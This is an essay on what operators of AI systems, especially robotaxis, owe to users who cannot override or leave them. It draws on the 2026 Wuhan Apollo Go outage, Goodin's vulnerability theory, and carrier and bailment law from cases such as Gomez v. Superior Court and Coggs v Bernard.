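# What the operator of an AI system owes to users who cannot override or leave it

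## What it means to depend on a system one cannot correct or leave

Some people rely on AI systems that they can neither correct nor safely stop using. Examples include a passenger in a driverless car, a person whose software agent is at work in her bank accounts, and a person who depends every day on a care system that runs on a company's servers. What the company behind the system owes these people is a moral question, but several of the main answers draw on the law, which records how earlier generations judged similar kinds of dependence. One answer treats the company as a common carrier, a business that offers to carry anyone's person or goods for payment, and holds it to heightened care, a standard stricter than reasonable care. Another compares it to a bailee, who holds someone else's property and must return it or deal with it as agreed. A third treats it as a fiduciary, who has undertaken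 to use power in another person's interest and owes that person loyalty. Other answers rely on contract terms, competition and ordinary liability, or would give users the power to stop the system or leave it.

### The Wuhan robotaxi failure

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 driverless taxis stopped on the streets of Wuhan, in central China. They belonged to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu. Police began receiving reports of blocked roads at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Police attributed the stoppage to a "system malfunction" and reported no injuries (AP, 2026). However, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions online videos of rear-end collisions.

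A passenger's experience depended largely on where the car had stopped. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) describes one rider whose car stalled just after a turn and displayed a message that staff would arrive in about five minutes. When no one had come after ten minutes, the rider pressed the emergency button, reached customer service within seconds, opened the door and walked away.

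Lu Guanggu's car stopped that evening on an elevated section of Wuhan's Third Ring Road. Wang reports that the doors opened but Lu stayed inside because of the heavy traffic. The app still showed the trip as active, nobody answered his repeated calls, and an automated voice in the car mentioned a "network issue" only after half an hour. A journey of about 20 minutes took nearly two hours. City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* describes a passenger surnamed Lu, apparently the same man, whose video showed calls from the car's rear screen cutting off automatically. Another passenger, in Insurance Journal's *Baidu Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Ride in Wuhan, Trap Passengers*, made more than a dozen calls over 30 minutes before customer service answered and asked him to remain in the car. He stayed for an hour and then called the police, who found someone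 to drive the car somewhere he could get out.

Baidu suspended its Apollo Go service in Wuhan. In April, according to unnamed sources in The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), the Chinese authorities also stopped issuing new licences for autonomous cars nationwide, which prevented companies from adding vehicles, beginning new tests or entering new cities. Tessier's *Robotaxis en Chine* (2026) reported in July that licensing had resumed after nearly three months, but only for testing. Apollo Go returned to some outlying districts of Wuhan in August. FintecDaily found that by early September Baidu had still not published the cause of the failure or the changes it had made. Lu received a free ride, another free trip and two 20-yuan vouchers as compensation, which he told Wang did not reflect the lost time or the distress.

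### Override and exit

The operator of an AI system is the company or institution that runs it and can direct, change or stop it while someone depends on it. In Wuhan, the operator was Baidu. A user is anyone who relies on the system at the time, whether or not they pay for it. An override is the power to correct or stop what the system is doing, and exit is the power to leave it safely and without undue hardship. A dependent user is someone who has neither power at a given moment.

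That definition depends heavily on the words "safely" and "bearable". According to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026), a traffic officer pointed out that the car doors worked and that some passengers hesitated to use them because of the traffic. The rider at the corner had exit, but Lu, in the same kind of car during the same failure, did not, even though his door worked.

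Lu's decision to stay should not count as consent to the wait. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* summarises A. John Simmons's conditions for treating inaction as consent, one of which is that refusing must be possible and not "extraordinarily costly". Leaving would have meant stepping out among moving trucks, which fails that condition. The same condition applies to less dramatic cases, such as a user who keeps a service because leaving it would mean losing years of records.

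The term "override" needs similar care, because stopping a system is different from correcting it. China's mandatory safety standards for autonomous vehicles, including robotaxis, will require a deactivation override from 1 July 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Switching off automated driving may be valuable in a car that is heading for a wall, but it would not have helped Lu, who needed somebody to move a car that had already stopped.

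### How control goes missing

A user can lack control for several different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason.

Sometimes users cannot correct a system because it was designed that way. The builder of a self-driving car may leave out the steering wheel, or an operator may lock the settings. This may be justified, because a passenger who grabs the controls at speed can kill people outside the car. But an operator that withholds control for such reasons must still provide another way to deal with faults, since it has removed the usual one.

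In other cases the control exists but the user cannot work it. A small child cannot use an emergency menu, a person with dementia may not remember that one exists, and a sleeping person will not see a warning. Lack of knowledge can also incapacitate a user, since someone who cannot tell what a software agent is doing has little use for a button that stops it. Because more buttons would not help any of these people, they need either another person with authority to act for them or a system that reaches a safe state on its own.

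Lu could not leave the car safely, and the remedy in that case is to remove the danger. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that cars in such a failure should ideally pull over to the roadside instead of stopping in active lanes. Most passengers could then get out if the door worked, even if everything else about the car was still broken.

A user can also become dependent more gradually, when nothing prevents her from leaving but she would lose money, data, health or company by doing so. This is the hardest kind of dependence to judge, because nearly every change of service involves some loss, and not every inconvenience makes a person dependent. A plausible test is whether a reasonable person would put up with treatment she would otherwise refuse, just to avoid the loss.

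Finally, an institution may impose the system. A hospital, employer or public agency picks the software, and the patient, worker or claimant can escape it only by giving up the treatment, job or benefit. The operator's customer is the institution, which can leave when it likes, so competition among operators may help the institution a good deal but the user very little.

These causes often combine, and they come and go. A robotaxi passenger can decline the ride before boarding, cannot get out on the expressway, and can leave at the destination. Dependence in this sense describes a person's situation at a given time, not a weak or needy class of people. A healthy 26-year-old (the age of the man whom the police helped out of his car) can become dependent within seconds.

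### Three cases

The first of three cases for testing any account of the operator's duties is a passenger in Wuhan, in a car without controls she can use. Her dependence is physical and brief. She is at risk of bodily harm, and the operator may be the only party able to move the car quickly.

The second case is hypothetical but ordinary. A woman gives an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on her behalf, access to her accounts and asks it to sell some shares, pay the deposit on a flat and cancel her old lease. The agent has sold the shares and cancelled the lease when something goes wrong, and the deposit is due that afternoon. She can stop the agent, which is an override of a kind, but she would be left without the shares, the lease or the flat, and she may not know which steps it has completed. To leave, she needs someone to finish the work or undo it.

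In the third case, also imaginary, a man living alone relies on a companion and care system that runs on an operator's machines, not his own. It reminds him to take his medicines, talks with him in the evenings and alerts his daughter if he does not answer. He could cancel tomorrow, but a replacement would not have his history, and he might miss doses while he learned to use it. The difficulty of switching and some incapacity keep him with the system. The operator can change it or shut it down without touching anything in his home.

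The passenger needs rescue within minutes, the account holder needs an accurate record and a way to regain access, and the man at home needs continuity over months. A duty that fits one of these cases may be useless in another.

### Who holds the power

Responsibility is harder to assign when several firms share control. The developer that built the underlying model or system is often a different company from the operator. TechNode's *China's Robotaxi enters London for first time* (2026) reported that Freenow, a ride-booking platform owned by the American company Lyft, announced in July 2026 that it would test robotaxis in London with Baidu's Apollo Go. If such a partnership carries the public, a passenger might book through one company and ride in a car that runs on another's software. One firm may be able to cancel the trip, another to move the car, and a third to restore the network connection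 between them.

The fairest rule is probably that each party is responsible for the problems it has the power to fix. Whoever can move the car should get it moving, and whoever wrote the faulty code should repair it. A passenger on a ring road cannot be expected to work out who is responsible for what, so the company whose help number appears on the screen has its own duty to answer and find the right party, however the firms later divide the cost. This is a moral claim, not a statement of existing law.

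It also gives operators a reason to explain failures. Zhu thought the Wuhan stoppage came from a break in communication between the cars and the remote Baidu systems that support them, not from the driving software. Without a published cause, outsiders cannot tell whether he was right or which company should have prevented the break.

### Why an operator might owe more than a stranger would

Everyone has some duties to everyone else. Philosophers call these natural duties, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of warning the person at the next bar stool that someone has poisoned her drink. Special obligations are duties to particular people that arise from a relationship or past act, such as a promise. An operator surely owes its users the natural duties, and three grounds might support special obligations as well.

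The most familiar ground for the operator's duty is that it undertook to help when it offered the ride, accepted the task or sold the care plan. An operator can also make an undertaking during a crisis. If it tells a passenger in a stalled car, through the car's screen, that staff are five minutes away, the passenger has reason to wait instead of calling the police, and the operator has taken on a duty beyond the original booking. But an operator can word its undertakings narrowly, for example by promising only "reasonable efforts" to complete a trip, which gives very little to a passenger stuck halfway.

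An operator's control over the danger gives it a duty to passengers even if it promised them nothing. The operator chose how the cars behave when they lose their connection, how many people answer the phones and whether anyone can move a stalled vehicle. It can reduce the risk at each of those points, and the passenger cannot. This duty extends to people who aren't passengers, such as the drivers behind a stopped car. Baidu may also have lost control during the failure, which would partly excuse it for those minutes. But if it built its fleet to depend on one connection, it had control over that decision.

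The third ground is that the operator profits from the dependence, so it should bear some of the burdens that come with it. Profit alone seems too weak a ground. A baker profits from hunger without owing customers any special care, and a charity that hosted the lonely man's care system for free would still do wrong if it switched the system off overnight. Profit still seems to affect how much expense an operator can fairly refuse, and it matters more when the income comes from the user's inability to leave rather than from the service itself.

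### Vulnerability as the source of duty

The political theorist Robert Goodin proposed a simpler foundation for special responsibilities in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985). In an article published the same year, *Vulnerabilities and Responsibilities*, he argued that these responsibilities arise from other people's vulnerability, and that we acquire them to the extent that others depend on our choices and actions. The traditional view bases them on voluntary commitment, holding that we owe more to clients and spouses because we took them on.

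Goodin's argument begins with relationships in which almost everyone accepts such duties, including family, friendship and professional service, and looks for what they share. *Promises and Contracts* explains that, on his account, even a promise binds mainly because the other person builds plans on it and so becomes open to betrayal. Goodin reasons that if dependence explains the accepted cases, it should produce the same kind of duty wherever else it occurs, including between people who never agreed to anything.

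In this theory, a person is always vulnerable to someone, with respect to some threat, and this limits the duty. Lu depended on Baidu to get him off the ring road, not to protect his savings. *The Vulnerability Principle*, an essay on Goodin's book, adds that people tied to a railway track are specially vulnerable in a way that people standing on it are not, because those standing can step aside. By the same reasoning, an operator's responsibility should grow as its users lose the ability to get out of harm's way themselves.

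Critics reply that this makes duties too easy to acquire, since someone else's reliance would be enough to burden a person or company. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of neighbours who start a reading group and declare everyone on the west side of town a member. The group is worthwhile, but a resident who never joined does not seem obliged to attend. Suppose the man living alone had used no care product and had instead arranged his medicines around a free general-purpose chatbot, whose operator did not know he was doing so. On a strict reading of Goodin, his reliance alone would give that operator a special responsibility.

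The objection succeeds against the strict reading, at least until the operator learns of the reliance or ought to expect it. It is much weaker in the case of Baidu, which invited passengers into its cars, or a firm that sells a care system to people living alone, because these operators chose to create the dependence. Goodin's defender can add that responsibility comes in degrees. The chatbot's operator, once aware that people use it this way, might owe them only a clear warning and some notice before closing the service.

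Another difficulty is that if the duty falls on whoever is able to help, it may fall on the wrong party. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, stalled Waymo robotaxis blocked roads and impeded emergency vehicles. *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Mary Ellen Carroll, the head of the city's emergency department, who complained that responders were becoming "a default roadside assistance for these vehicles". The responders were right to help, since they were there and able to, as the police were in Wuhan, but Carroll's complaint is fair. The stranded passengers' vulnerability explains why someone had to come to them, but the operator's duty to come first, and to pay when others come in its place, depends on what it undertook, controlled and earned.

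## The carrier view: whoever takes charge of people owes them special care

In *Treadwell v. Whittier* (1889), a customer was injured when a shop's hydraulic lift fell. The California Supreme Court held the shopkeepers to the standard of a stagecoach or railway company, even though they were not in the travel business. The judges reasoned that people in a lift cannot help themselves if the machinery breaks, so whoever runs it must use the utmost care. They thought the same of anyone to whose control people "submit their bodies" at the risk of life or limb. More than a century later, this passage became part of the argument in *Gomez v. Superior Court* (2005), in which the same court considered who counts as a carrier of passengers.

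### Why passengers might deserve more than ordinary care

The carrier view, as a moral claim, is that anyone who takes over a person's power to protect herself must also protect her. Most people on a road do part of the work of keeping themselves safe. A driver who sees the car ahead swerve can brake, and a pedestrian can wait on the kerb. A passenger has handed her part to someone else. She cannot brake or choose the lane, and in a driverless car she cannot tell whether the connection to the operator is sound. Unless the operator does her part as well as its own, she has less protection than she would have had at the wheel.

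The Colorado Supreme Court relied on this idea in 1964, in a case about a stagecoach ride at a replica mining town. The riders had "given up their freedom of movement and actions" and could do nothing to prevent an accident, so the owners owed them the highest degree of care. The court thought it unimportant whether the ride counted as transport.

Another argument for special care is that many passengers need to travel. A Connecticut court observed in 1923 that people who travel on business have practically no choice but to put themselves in a carrier's care. Someone who must get to work cannot stay at home until the railway installs better brakes. Her need makes it harder for the railway to argue that she accepted the danger when she bought a ticket, even though it does not make the train more dangerous.

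### What a carrier owes

Carriers have several duties, and a court or legislature can keep one and drop another. The duty to carry anyone who applies concerns people not yet on board and raises separate problems about refusal. The duty to carry passengers safely begins with the journey.

American courts developed the strict version of the safety duty in stagecoach cases. English law already held carriers of goods liable for almost any loss, and in 1839 the United States Supreme Court adopted a milder rule for people. A coach owner had to carry passengers safely "as far as human care and foresight can go", but did not guarantee that they would arrive unhurt. California put a similar rule into its Civil Code in 1872, and it is still in force. Section 2100 requires anyone who carries people for payment to use "the utmost care and diligence". Section 2101 is stricter about vehicles, and no amount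 of care excuses a carrier that provides an unfit one. Another section forbids unreasonable delay.

However, the duty of care under the code does not depend only on how helpless the passenger is. A carrier that charges nothing owes only ordinary care, although a passenger on a free trial ride is just as unable to stop the car as one who has paid. California's courts also limit "utmost" care to what is compatible with the kind of vehicle and the practical running of the business.

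American law does not generally require people to rescue strangers, but it makes exceptions for certain relationships. Section 314A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American case law that the American Law Institute published in 1965, lists carrier and passenger first among them. The carrier must take reasonable action to protect passengers against unreasonable risks of physical harm. Once it knows, or has reason to know, that a passenger is ill or injured, it must also give first aid and look after the passenger until someone else can. Both duties apply even when the carrier did not cause the problem. The Restatement does not bind courts by itself, but many have adopted this rule.

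Section 314A requires reasonable action, not utmost care. On the Wuhan ring road, Lu Guanggu most urgently needed somebody to answer his calls and move the car. The section would require a carrier that knew of his situation to take reasonable steps to help him, whether or not it also owed heightened care in designing the car.

### The Disneyland case

In June 2000 Cristina Moreno, a 23-year-old from Spain on her honeymoon, rode the Indiana Jones attraction at Disneyland. Its jeep-style vehicles ran on a track, and according to her family's lawsuit, a computer could vary their movements in 160,000 combinations. The family alleged that the violent shaking caused bleeding in her brain. She had several operations and died that September.

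Her estate sued Disney under sections 2100 and 2101, among other claims. The trial judge dismissed the carrier claims before hearing any evidence, reasoning that the ride's main purpose was entertainment. In *Gomez* the California Supreme Court disagreed, four to three, and held that the operator of a roller coaster or similar ride can be a carrier of persons for reward. The court allowed the estate to pursue its claims but did not decide whether the ride had injured Moreno or whether Disney had been careless.

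Justice Moreno, who shared the victim's surname by coincidence, wrote for the majority. He relied on a long series of Californian cases that had treated the operators of lifts, escalators, ski lifts, mule trains and sightseeing flights as carriers. Passengers on a sightseeing flight fly for pleasure and land where they took off, but they still depend on the pilot. The majority saw no reason to give less protection to people on a roller coaster, who want the illusion of danger but trust the operator to keep them safe.

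Justice Chin's dissent began by noting that the legislators of 1872 had stagecoaches, steamboats and railways in mind. He thought that a ride meant only to thrill people was not transport, and warned that the majority's reasoning might make the owner of a mechanical bull a carrier. He also argued that a thrill ride could always be slower, lower or less bumpy, so its operator might never meet a standard of utmost care without spoiling the ride. A bus company can pursue safety without limit because its passengers want a perfectly smooth journey. Chin also thought the higher standard unnecessary, since ordinary care already becomes more demanding as the danger grows.

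Anthony Sebok, a law professor, sided with the dissenters. In *The California Supreme Court's Ruling on the "Indiana Jones" Ride*, Sebok (2005) argued that courts had required the utmost care of carriers because the public depended on a handful of coach, ferry and rail lines. People still depend on buses and trains in that way, but not on a simulated jeep chase. He accused the majority of treating the ride like a jeep because it looked like one, and proposed classifying vehicles by function.

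A robotaxi easily passes Sebok's test because it does the work of a taxi. His criticism is still a problem for anyone who bases the carrier view entirely on surrendered control. If only public need justifies heightened care, a helpless user of an inessential product has no special claim to it. That seems too harsh morally, since a woman strapped into a jeep she cannot stop is no safer because she got in for fun. Need seems to matter more to whether an operator may turn people away or ask them to accept a known risk than to how carefully it should treat them once they are on board.

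### Bumper cars and the rider's own control

Seven years after *Gomez*, the California Supreme Court held in *Nalwa v. Cedar Fair* (2012) that the operator of a bumper car ride was not a carrier. Smriti Nalwa had ridden the bumper cars at the Great America amusement park in July 2005 with her nine-year-old son, who steered. After bumps from the front and from behind, she put out a hand to brace herself and broke her wrist. Six of the seven justices ruled for the park.

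The bumper-car riders' control explains nearly all of the difference from *Gomez* on the carrier claim. The park's staff set the maximum speed, inspected the cars and could cut the power, but riders decided when to turn and accelerate. The court contrasted them with roller-coaster riders, who surrender their freedom of movement to the operator. It added that bumper-car riders are playing a game, not being carried anywhere, though this too is largely because they steer.

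Nalwa also lost her separate claim for ordinary negligence, for a reason unrelated to control. Californian law does not require the organisers of active recreation to remove risks that are part of the activity, and bumping is the purpose of a bumper car ride. Justice Kennard, the only dissenter, objected to that rule. The court distinguished recreation from daily travel, which people cannot avoid as freely, and noted that the rule does not cover ordinary car accidents. A robotaxi operator could therefore get little help from this part of the decision.

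Nalwa herself was not steering, but the court looked at what riders in general could do, and her nine-year-old's control was enough to defeat her claim. Applied to AI systems, that approach would disadvantage anyone who cannot work a control that most people can. A fairer test would be whether the injured person, or someone acting for her, could have used the control.

The judgment is more helpful on which risks the user's control must cover. The court's reasoning concerned the risks of bumping, which riders could influence by steering. If a faulty car had given Nalwa an electric shock, her son's steering wheel would have been irrelevant. By the same logic, being able to choose the destination or press a button to end the trip does not give a robotaxi passenger control over the risk of stopping in a fast lane. Operators should not be able to lower their duties by adding buttons that don't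 affect the danger in question.

### Extending the duty to the makers of automated vehicles

Two writers at Seattle University School of Law proposed extending carriers' heightened duty of care to manufacturers. In 2013, Dylan LeValley, then a student there, argued that courts should hold the makers of autonomous vehicles liable for even the slightest negligence. Monarrez (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers*, revived the proposal after several fatal crashes. Neither proposal is law.

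Monarrez admits that a car maker is not a common carrier, because it builds the means of transport and does not offer to transport anyone. He picks out two features that courts look for in a carrier: control over the manner of transport, and passengers who have placed themselves in its care. In a fully automated car, the passenger decides when and where to travel, but the maker's software decides how, including when to brake and change lanes. An owner can rotate the tyres, but she cannot repair the proprietary software, which the maker keeps changing through remote updates. By encouraging her to let the car drive, the maker also invites her to place herself in its care.

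The argument from updates is the best part of this. *Treadwell* put the duty on the people who ran the lift rather than on its builder, with good reason, because a builder normally has no further involvement after delivering a lift. A developer that can change how a car drives with an overnight update is still involved, and has begun to resemble an operator.

The argument from encouragement is weaker, since nearly every manufacturer encourages people to rely on its products. Some of Monarrez's examples also count against him, because the drivers in his accounts of crashes and inattention involving Tesla's Autopilot had steering wheels and were supposed to use them. He replies that a person who has stopped paying attention may make things worse by grabbing the wheel. This is true and supports a duty to design for inattentive people, but such a driver is still not in the position of someone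 in a car without controls. The proposal fits a robotaxi company much better than the manufacturers for whom LeValley and Monarrez wrote it, because a robotaxi company offers people rides.

### How the law treats robotaxis now

California regulates robotaxi companies as "charter-party carriers", businesses that carry passengers by motor vehicle for payment. CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposed decision that the California Public Utilities Commission circulated in September, sets out the arrangement. A company must get a permit for its driverless vehicles from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles and then apply to the commission if it wants to carry passengers. Waymo operates under this system, and CPUC (2026) approved one of its filings in August.

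The permit does not settle which standard of care applies. The statute covers carriers "whether in common or contract carriage", so a company can hold the permit without being a common carrier. Tesla also has a permit, according to EVXL's *Tesla's California "Robotaxi" Is a Limo Service, State Regulator Confirms* (2026), although a commission official said in March that the company was running a chauffeur service, not an autonomous one. In *Gomez* the California Supreme Court expressly separated the regulator's definition of a common carrier from the one that applies in injury suits. Ski lifts, for instance, fall outside the regulator's definition, but their operators are common carriers when an injured skier sues.

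Under the Civil Code, anyone who offers to carry the public is a common carrier, and a robotaxi company that sells rides through an app seems to qualify. No court appears to have ruled on this. The closest decision concerns cars with drivers. Insurance Journal's *Judge Rejects Uber Denial of Liability in Student's Death on Freeway* (2021) reports that a California trial judge, Ethan Schulman, treated Uber as a common carrier whose duty to a passenger continued until she reached a relatively safe place. Schulman did not need to decide whether Uber's drivers were independent contractors, as the company had argued.

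In 2026, an arbitrator rejected a similar argument, found Uber liable for its driver's negligence, and ordered the company to pay $40 million over a stranded passenger's death on a highway (Sumagaysay, 2026, *Uber ordered to pay $40 million after stranded passenger killed on highway*). An arbitrator's award binds the parties but does not set a precedent for the courts.

Arbitration may be one reason the law on robotaxis develops slowly. In *Get way more money on your Waymo cases*, written for fellow lawyers who represent injured people, Cowan (2026) explains that Waymo's terms send account holders' injury claims to arbitration. Guests in someone else's ride may or may not be bound by those terms. A pedestrian without an account can go to court, but is not a passenger and so cannot ask a judge to decide what a carrier owes its passengers. Cowan recommends claims for negligence and defective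 products and does not discuss carrier liability.

### New York's return to reasonable care

The main objection to heightened care is that it adds nothing useful to ordinary negligence law. The fullest judicial statement of this objection is the New York Court of Appeals' decision in *Bethel v. New York City Transit Authority* (1998). In June 1989 a man sat down on a Manhattan bus, and the seat, which folded up to make room for wheelchairs, collapsed under him. Repair records showed that mechanics had worked on a "Lift Wheelchair" 11 days earlier, and he argued that a proper inspection then would have revealed the fault. The trial judge told the jurors to hold the Transit Authority to the highest degree of care that human prudence could suggest, and they found for the passenger.

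New York's highest court ordered a new trial and abolished the special standard. Judges had adopted it when steam railways were new and injured many people, but public transport had since become at least as safe as private travel. The court also thought the standard incoherent. If reasonable care means all the care that a sensible person would take in the circumstances, nobody can sensibly be asked for more. Those circumstances include how serious the danger is and "any special relationship of dependency" between the parties. The court thought that telling jurors a carrier owes something extraordinary only encourages them to search for a fault.

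The old rule had also produced odd distinctions. In New York, it applied to defects in a vehicle's machinery, but the driver owed only ordinary care. Driverless cars would make that distinction absurd. If a human driver and a computer made the same bad turn, only the passenger in the automated car could demand the higher standard, because her driver was equipment.

California and New York therefore disagree less than they seem to. Both accept that an operator must do more for people who cannot protect themselves, but New York's judges, like Chin in his *Gomez* dissent, think reasonable care already requires it.

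### A worked example

To illustrate this reply, suppose that a robotaxi fleet makes a million trips a year, and that in 100 of them the car loses its connection and stops in moving traffic. If the car stays there, the chance of a serious injury is 2 per cent, and such an injury does harm equivalent to $500,000. The expected harm from each stoppage is then $10,000. A backup system that steers disconnected cars to the roadside would cost the operator $600,000 a year and prevent 80 per cent of the injuries.

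A common approach to reasonable care, associated with the American judge Learned Hand, compares the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. In one hypothetical case, the car has a handle that lets passengers bring it to the roadside themselves, and three-quarters of them do so in time. In a second, there is no handle, so only the operator can act.

| | Passengers can also act | Only the operator can act |
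|---|---|---|
| Stoppages that remain dangerous | 25 | 100 |
| Expected harm per year | $250,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Harm the backup would prevent | $200,000 | $800,000 |
| Cost of the backup | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| Does reasonable care require it? | No | Yes |

The operator's duty has grown because its passengers are helpless. That growth did not require a special standard, and to that extent New York's judges were right.

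But the 25 passengers in the handle column who do not use it may be asleep, very young or unable to understand it, and each of them still faces the full 2 per cent risk. They are few only because the other passengers can use the handle. If the operator can tell which cars they are in, it should look for a cheaper measure aimed at them. A measure that reliably got such a person out of danger would be worth up to $10,000 for each stoppage.

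### What the higher standard could still add

If the backup cost $900,000 and the handle were removed, the backup would cost $100,000 more than the harm it would prevent, so the simple comparison would no longer require it. A standard of utmost care probably would, because the backup is practicable and the extra $100,000 comes to ten cents a trip. At $20 million, or $20 a trip, the backup might put the operator out of business, and even California law would be unlikely to require it. Between those prices, it is unclear what the higher standard requires, which is a weakness.

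Whether passengers are entitled to those extra ten cents is partly a moral question. One objection is that the operator could prevent more harm by spending the money elsewhere. A defender of the carrier view would answer that a company that has removed people's means of protecting themselves should give their injuries more weight than its own savings, dollar for dollar. That answer has some force when the amounts are small, but it cannot justify unlimited spending on one danger at the expense of others.

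The higher standard may be more useful when nobody knows the numbers. In this example, the $900,000 system pays for itself if the chance of injury is above 2.25 per cent instead of 2. With 100 stoppages a year, that is a difference of one injury in four years, nine instead of eight, which no operator could detect from its own experience. A duty of utmost care could be read as requiring the operator to settle such doubts in the passenger's favour. A reasonable operator should also allow for uncertainty, but a standard of reasonable care leaves it more room to choose the convenient estimate.

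In *Boyd v Manhattan & Bronx Surface Transit Operating Authority* (2007), the New York Court of Appeals held that an injured bus passenger had to prove that the bus company knew of the defect or would have known with reasonable care. She had hurt her shoulder and hand when a metal strap slid out of position. The trial judge had thought that, once she showed a defect, the company had to prove that it could not have discovered it. The Court of Appeals added that judges should avoid suggesting to juries that a carrier's duty is special.

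A passenger can see a loose strap and an engineer can examine it, but a fault in driving software may leave evidence only in the operator's own records. Cowan advises lawyers to demand sensor data and remote-assistance logs at once, and expects companies to resist by claiming trade secrets. A dependent user who has to prove what the operator knew can therefore lose a good claim, even if the law sets a high enough standard of care. Section 2101 of California's code avoids part of this problem in claims against carriers, because a carrier that provides an unfit vehicle is not excused by having taken care. It is unsettled whether that rule would cover every mistake by driving software.

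New York could give passengers much the same protection without reviving heightened care by requiring operators to preserve and disclose their records and explain why a system failed. On balance, that seems the better remedy for hidden faults, because requiring extraordinary care does little for a passenger who cannot find out what happened.

### Software that carries nobody

California's duty of utmost care, in section 2100, protects only people, and only while someone is carrying them. A lawyer might stretch the state's definition of a common carrier, which includes those who carry "persons, property, or messages", to cover an AI agent that sends emails, but the duty would still do little for the agent's user.

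The reasoning in *Treadwell* goes further than the statute. Chin pointed out in his dissent that the judges of 1889 had not cited the carriage statutes. They had treated the shopkeepers like carriers as a matter of policy, because the shopkeepers had control of customers' bodies. An insulin pump run by remote software carries nobody, but its user has submitted her body to it in much the same sense and may be unable to correct a wrong dose. Morally, the carrier view applies to the pump's operator as strongly as to Baidu. The same would be true for operators of automated sedation systems and powered exoskeletons used by patients.

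The carrier comparison fits less well for the man who lives alone with a companion and care system. He takes his medicines himself, so the system's operator does not control his body as a lift operator does. But the system has taken over the job of raising the alarm if he stops answering, and his safety depends on it. For that job, the duty to aid in section 314A is a better model than the duty of safe carriage. The section also covers anyone who takes custody of another person in a way that removes the normal opportunities for protection, and its commentary suggests that the law is moving slowly towards a duty to help in any relationship of dependence. An operator that sells an alarm service and receives a sign of trouble should act on it. Courts have not established that such software creates a relationship of this kind. The man's freedom to telephone his daughter himself also counts against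 treating him as if he were in custody, although it does not help him once he has fallen and cannot reach the telephone.

The carrier view is least useful for the woman whose agent has sold her shares and cancelled her lease. She may lose her home, but nobody has taken charge of her body, and the operator can hardly be said to be transporting her. The operator still owes her reasonable care, and should take more care the less she is able to see or undo what the agent has done. But her complaint is that the operator's system handled her property, and she wants it back or a proper account of where it went.

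## The bailment view: whoever holds another's property must guard and return it

In a bailment, the bailee holds something for its owner, the bailor, as a dry cleaner holds a customer's coat. The bailment view of AI is that an operator that takes charge of a user's property has a moral duty to guard it, use it only as she agreed, return it when she asks and explain any loss.

### Spilt brandy

William Bernard undertook to move some barrels of brandy about half a mile across London for John Coggs, without payment. A barrel broke during unloading, and Coggs lost 150 gallons. In *Coggs v Bernard* (1703), the judges held Bernard liable, even though English law does not normally enforce a promise that someone makes for nothing in return. Justice Gould based the claim on "the particular trust reposed in the defendant", which Bernard had accepted by taking on the job. Bernard would not have been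 liable if he had promised to move the barrels and never turned up, but once he had them, he had to be careful with them.

The same reasoning applies to free AI services. An operator's duty comes from having taken charge of a user's files, so it cannot excuse losing them on the ground that she paid nothing.

Chief Justice Holt used the case to sort bailments into six classes. Later writers matched the level of care to whoever benefited.

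| Holt's class | Example | Who benefits | Care traditionally owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safekeeping without payment | A suitcase left with a friend | Owner | Slight |
| Free loan | A borrowed bicycle | Holder | Great |
| Hire | A rented van | Both | Ordinary |
| Pawn | A watch held against a loan | Both | Ordinary |
| Paid carriage or work | A car at a mechanic's | Both | Ordinary |
| Unpaid carriage or work | Coggs's brandy | Owner | Slight |

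The sources conflict on the last row. Holt held Bernard liable for simple carelessness, while Schouler's *Law of Bailments* (1905) required only slight care of people who do unpaid work on someone's goods. Modern English law generally expects reasonable care from bailees, and that standard suits AI services better than the old scale. An agent that is free to use may still bring its operator customers or data, so both sides usually benefit, and a user who pays nothing can lose as much as one who subscribes.

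### Guarding what the user hands over

A bailee must take reasonable care but does not insure the owner against every accident. A car left with an automated parking system is a clear modern case, because the machinery may lift it to a shelf that the owner cannot reach. The operator is at fault if badly maintained machinery crushes the car's door, but not if lightning strikes a well-kept building and damages the car.

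AI agents take charge of intangible things. According to Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty*, they may ask for login credentials, financial and health records, past messages and live control of a computer. A password works much like a key, so the operator should store it securely, limit what the agent can open with it and watch for anyone else using it. The operator should also back up users' files. Grimmelmann and Mulligan (2023), in *Data Property*, suggest that customers might reasonably keep copies too. That is fair to expect of a business, but much less so of the man who lives alone with a care system and may not know where its record of him is.

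*Bailments and the Storage, Shipment, and Leasing of Goods*, a textbook chapter, describes the rental of a safe-deposit box as a bailment, even though the bank does not know what is in the box and cannot open it without the customer's key. Similarly, an operator's inability to read encrypted files may not excuse it from responsibility for them.

A bank normally owns the money its customers deposit and owes them an equal sum, so a deposit is a debt rather than a bailment. An AI agent that can pay bills from a customer's account usually holds only the power to move money, and the operator should guard that power as carefully as it would guard a key.

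### Using it only as agreed

In his dissent in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), a US Supreme Court case about phone records, Justice Neil Gorsuch gave examples of misuse, such as a valet lending a diner's car to a friend or a neighbour putting a dog they are minding up for adoption. A bailee who uses the thing in a way the owner did not allow commits conversion, and careful use, such as safe driving by the valet's friend, is no excuse. The owner may be able to claim the thing's full value.

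An agent given a woman's email password to cancel her lease should therefore not read her emails from the hospital. The same duty limits how an operator may use her data for profit, and such use also raises a conflict of interest.

Instructions to agents are often vague. "Tidy my files" might or might not include deleting old drafts. When the parties haven't agreed on terms, bailment law infers them from their conduct. A sensible inference for agents is that permission to handle something does not include permission to do anything to it that the owner cannot undo.

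A user also cannot give permission on someone else's behalf. She can give an agent access to her account on a website, but the site's owner may still object to the agent. Wu (2026) reports that in March 2026 a federal district court barred Perplexity, an AI company, from deploying its browser agent to help Amazon's customers shop on Amazon's site.

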